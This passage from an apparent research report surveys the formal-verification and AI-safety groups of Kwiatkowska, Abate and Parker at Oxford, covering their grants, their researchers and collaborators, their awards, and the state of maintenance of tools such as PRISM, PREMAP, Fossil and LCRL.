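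FUN2MODEL's description in CORDIS also calls for a "fundamental shift towards Bayesian methods", and three of the researchers it employed worked on Bayesian neural networks. The planned work went beyond network verification. One strand used probabilistic circuits (networks of sums and products that make certain probabilities quick to compute) to bound how far a causal intervention can change a model's conclusions. In another, people played a trust game against a program whose decisions followed a model of human reasoning.

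Kwiatkowska's funding has also shifted from projects she led to shared ones. Her two ERC grants were worth nearly €4.5 million, while in FAIR and ELSA her group is one of many participants. Every grant in the table that employed the group's members will have ended by December 2026. The group may have other income, so we can't infer its size next year from these end dates. Abate's SAINT is still running.

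### Who did the work

Doctoral students and researchers on fixed-term posts developed most of the methods in the earlier sections. The table combines the University of Oxford's list of Kwiatkowska's students and staff with the publications described in this report.

| Researcher | Doctorate with Kwiatkowska | Research post in her group | Main work described earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Wu | 2015–2020 | Innovate UK project, 2019–21 | Safe radius games, video |
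| Andrea Patane | 2017–2021 | FUN2MODEL, 2020–21 | Bayesian neural networks |
| Matthew Wicker | 2018–2022 | FUN2MODEL, 2021–22 | Image attacks, weight boxes |
| Gabriel Santos | 2015–2021 | FUN2MODEL, 2020–25 | Games with neural perception |
| Emanuele La Malfa | 2019–2023 | – | Text classifiers |
| Pascale Gourdeau | 2017–2023 | – | Limits of robust learning |
| Benjie Wang | 2019–2023 | – | Preimages |
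| Luca Laurenti | 2014–2018 | FUN2MODEL, 2019–21 | Bayesian neural networks |
| Xiaowei Huang | – | Mobile robotics grant and VERIWARE, 2015–17 | DLV |
| Wenjie Ruan | – | Mobile robotics grant, 2017–19 | DeepGO |
| Rui Yan | – | FUN2MODEL, 2021–24 | Games with neural perception |
| Xiyue Zhang | – | FUN2MODEL, 2022–24 | Preimages |
| Pian Yu | – | FUN2MODEL, 2022–24 | Planning among pedestrians |
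| Minghao Liu | – | FAIR, 2024–26 | Graph neural networks |

Several researchers changed subject. Laurenti's thesis was about noise in molecular systems, and Patane's was about Gaussian processes. Wang's was about causal reasoning with probabilistic circuits, although he also co-wrote the preimage papers. Daqian Shao, who wrote about text recognition and temporal logic, has since worked on learning from experts who know things missing from the recorded data. CORDIS lists his *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* under 2026 but doesn't label it a thesis.

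Most former members kept collaborating with the group after leaving Oxford. Wicker, Patane and Laurenti published with Kwiatkowska again in 2024. Lu Feng, who finished a doctorate with her in 2013, co-authored the work on the pedestrian planner, and Nicola Paoletti, a researcher on VERIWARE until 2016, co-authored the reach-avoid work for Bayesian neural networks.

Three other former members, Ernst Moritz Hahn, Ashutosh Trivedi and Dominik Wojtczak, held posts in Kwiatkowska's group between 2008 and 2013. They later co-developed a reinforcement learning method that gives its reward through an extra state. Shao and Kwiatkowska used it as one of the baselines for their own method.

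Tobias Lorenz of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, visited Oxford from September 2023 to February 2024. He wrote FullCert with Kwiatkowska and Fritz, who coordinates ELSA. Pedro Orvalho visited on an ELSA travel grant from October to December 2025 to work on verifying robots controlled by language models (Orvalho 2025, *ELSA Mobility Grant for a research visit @ the University of Oxford!*).

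### Abate's collaborators and the Birmingham group

Two of Abate's closest collaborators on certificates, Giacobbe and Diptarko Roy, are now at the University of Birmingham. They worked with him on requirements that have no Streett certificate. Giacobbe is also a member of Zeroth Research, a new non-profit in the city that builds software to generate and check proof certificates. Its other members include Greg Neustroev, who extended neural certificates to continuous time. Giacobbe has also applied certificates to hardware design with Daniel Kroening, who developed the logic-guided reinforcement learning with Hasanbeig and Abate.

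*Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, a page on the research funding site Manifund, lists £1,168,007 from ARIA for the Birmingham work but doesn't link the sum to a particular project. Payments on two existing grants were in arrears, so the team asked donors for a cash reserve to pay salaries and bills on time.

Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig developed the LCRL tool with Abate, and Alec Edwards and Andrea Peruffo built Fossil 2.0 with Abate. Fossil won HSCC's 2024 repeatability award, which recognises tool papers whose results other people can reproduce.

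Much of the recognition for Abate's group has come for work on AI safety that does not involve verifying networks. In 2023 the AAAI conference gave an Outstanding Paper Award to Abate and Joar Skalse for a study of what happens when inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from how they behave, relies on wrong assumptions about human behaviour. Skalse later shared first authorship of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A 2022 workshop paper on discouraging learning agents from causing side effects also won a prize.

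### Papers between the groups

The reach-avoid paper by Wicker and colleagues is the clearest case of joint work. It combines weight boxes from Kwiatkowska's group with the backward recursion common in Abate's field, and was published at a conference in 2021 and in a journal in 2024. Abate and Kwiatkowska also co-wrote a 2021 article on rational verification with seven others. Rational verification means determining which temporal-logic requirements a system satisfies in equilibrium, when each agent rationally pursues its own goal.

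Parker and Abate have worked together more often. Their collaboration began before Parker returned to Oxford in 2022, with the paper on controlling a drone from noise samples, which AAAI chose as its Distinguished Paper in 2022 from nearly 10,000 submissions. They then extended the method to unlimited time, and later collaborated on Schnitzer's work on environments that vary. CORDIS lists all three papers as outputs of FUN2MODEL, although Abate did not lead the grant.

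### Which software is still maintained

The FUN2MODEL team promised open-source software, built as an extension of PRISM "where practically feasible". They added concurrent games and their equilibria to PRISM-games, whose version 3.2.1 dates from 2025. Other results became separate programs, such as Wicker's DeepBayes and Parker's SafeDRL (both 2022) and Zhang's PREMAP (2025).

PRISM has the best maintenance record, with three releases between August 2025 and October 2026. Björklund and colleagues wrote PREMAP2 as a successor to PREMAP. The evidence of maintenance is older for the tools from Abate's group, since the Fossil 2.0 paper dates from 2023 and the LCRL paper from 2022. OXCAV keeps most of its code in public repositories, so others can reuse it, but that doesn't mean anyone still fixes faults. Anyone planning to build on Fossil or LCRL can first check its repository for recent changes.

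Staff continuity probably explains part of the difference. Parker has worked on PRISM since his doctorate, whereas the posts that funded work on DeepBayes and PREMAP ended in 2022 and 2024.
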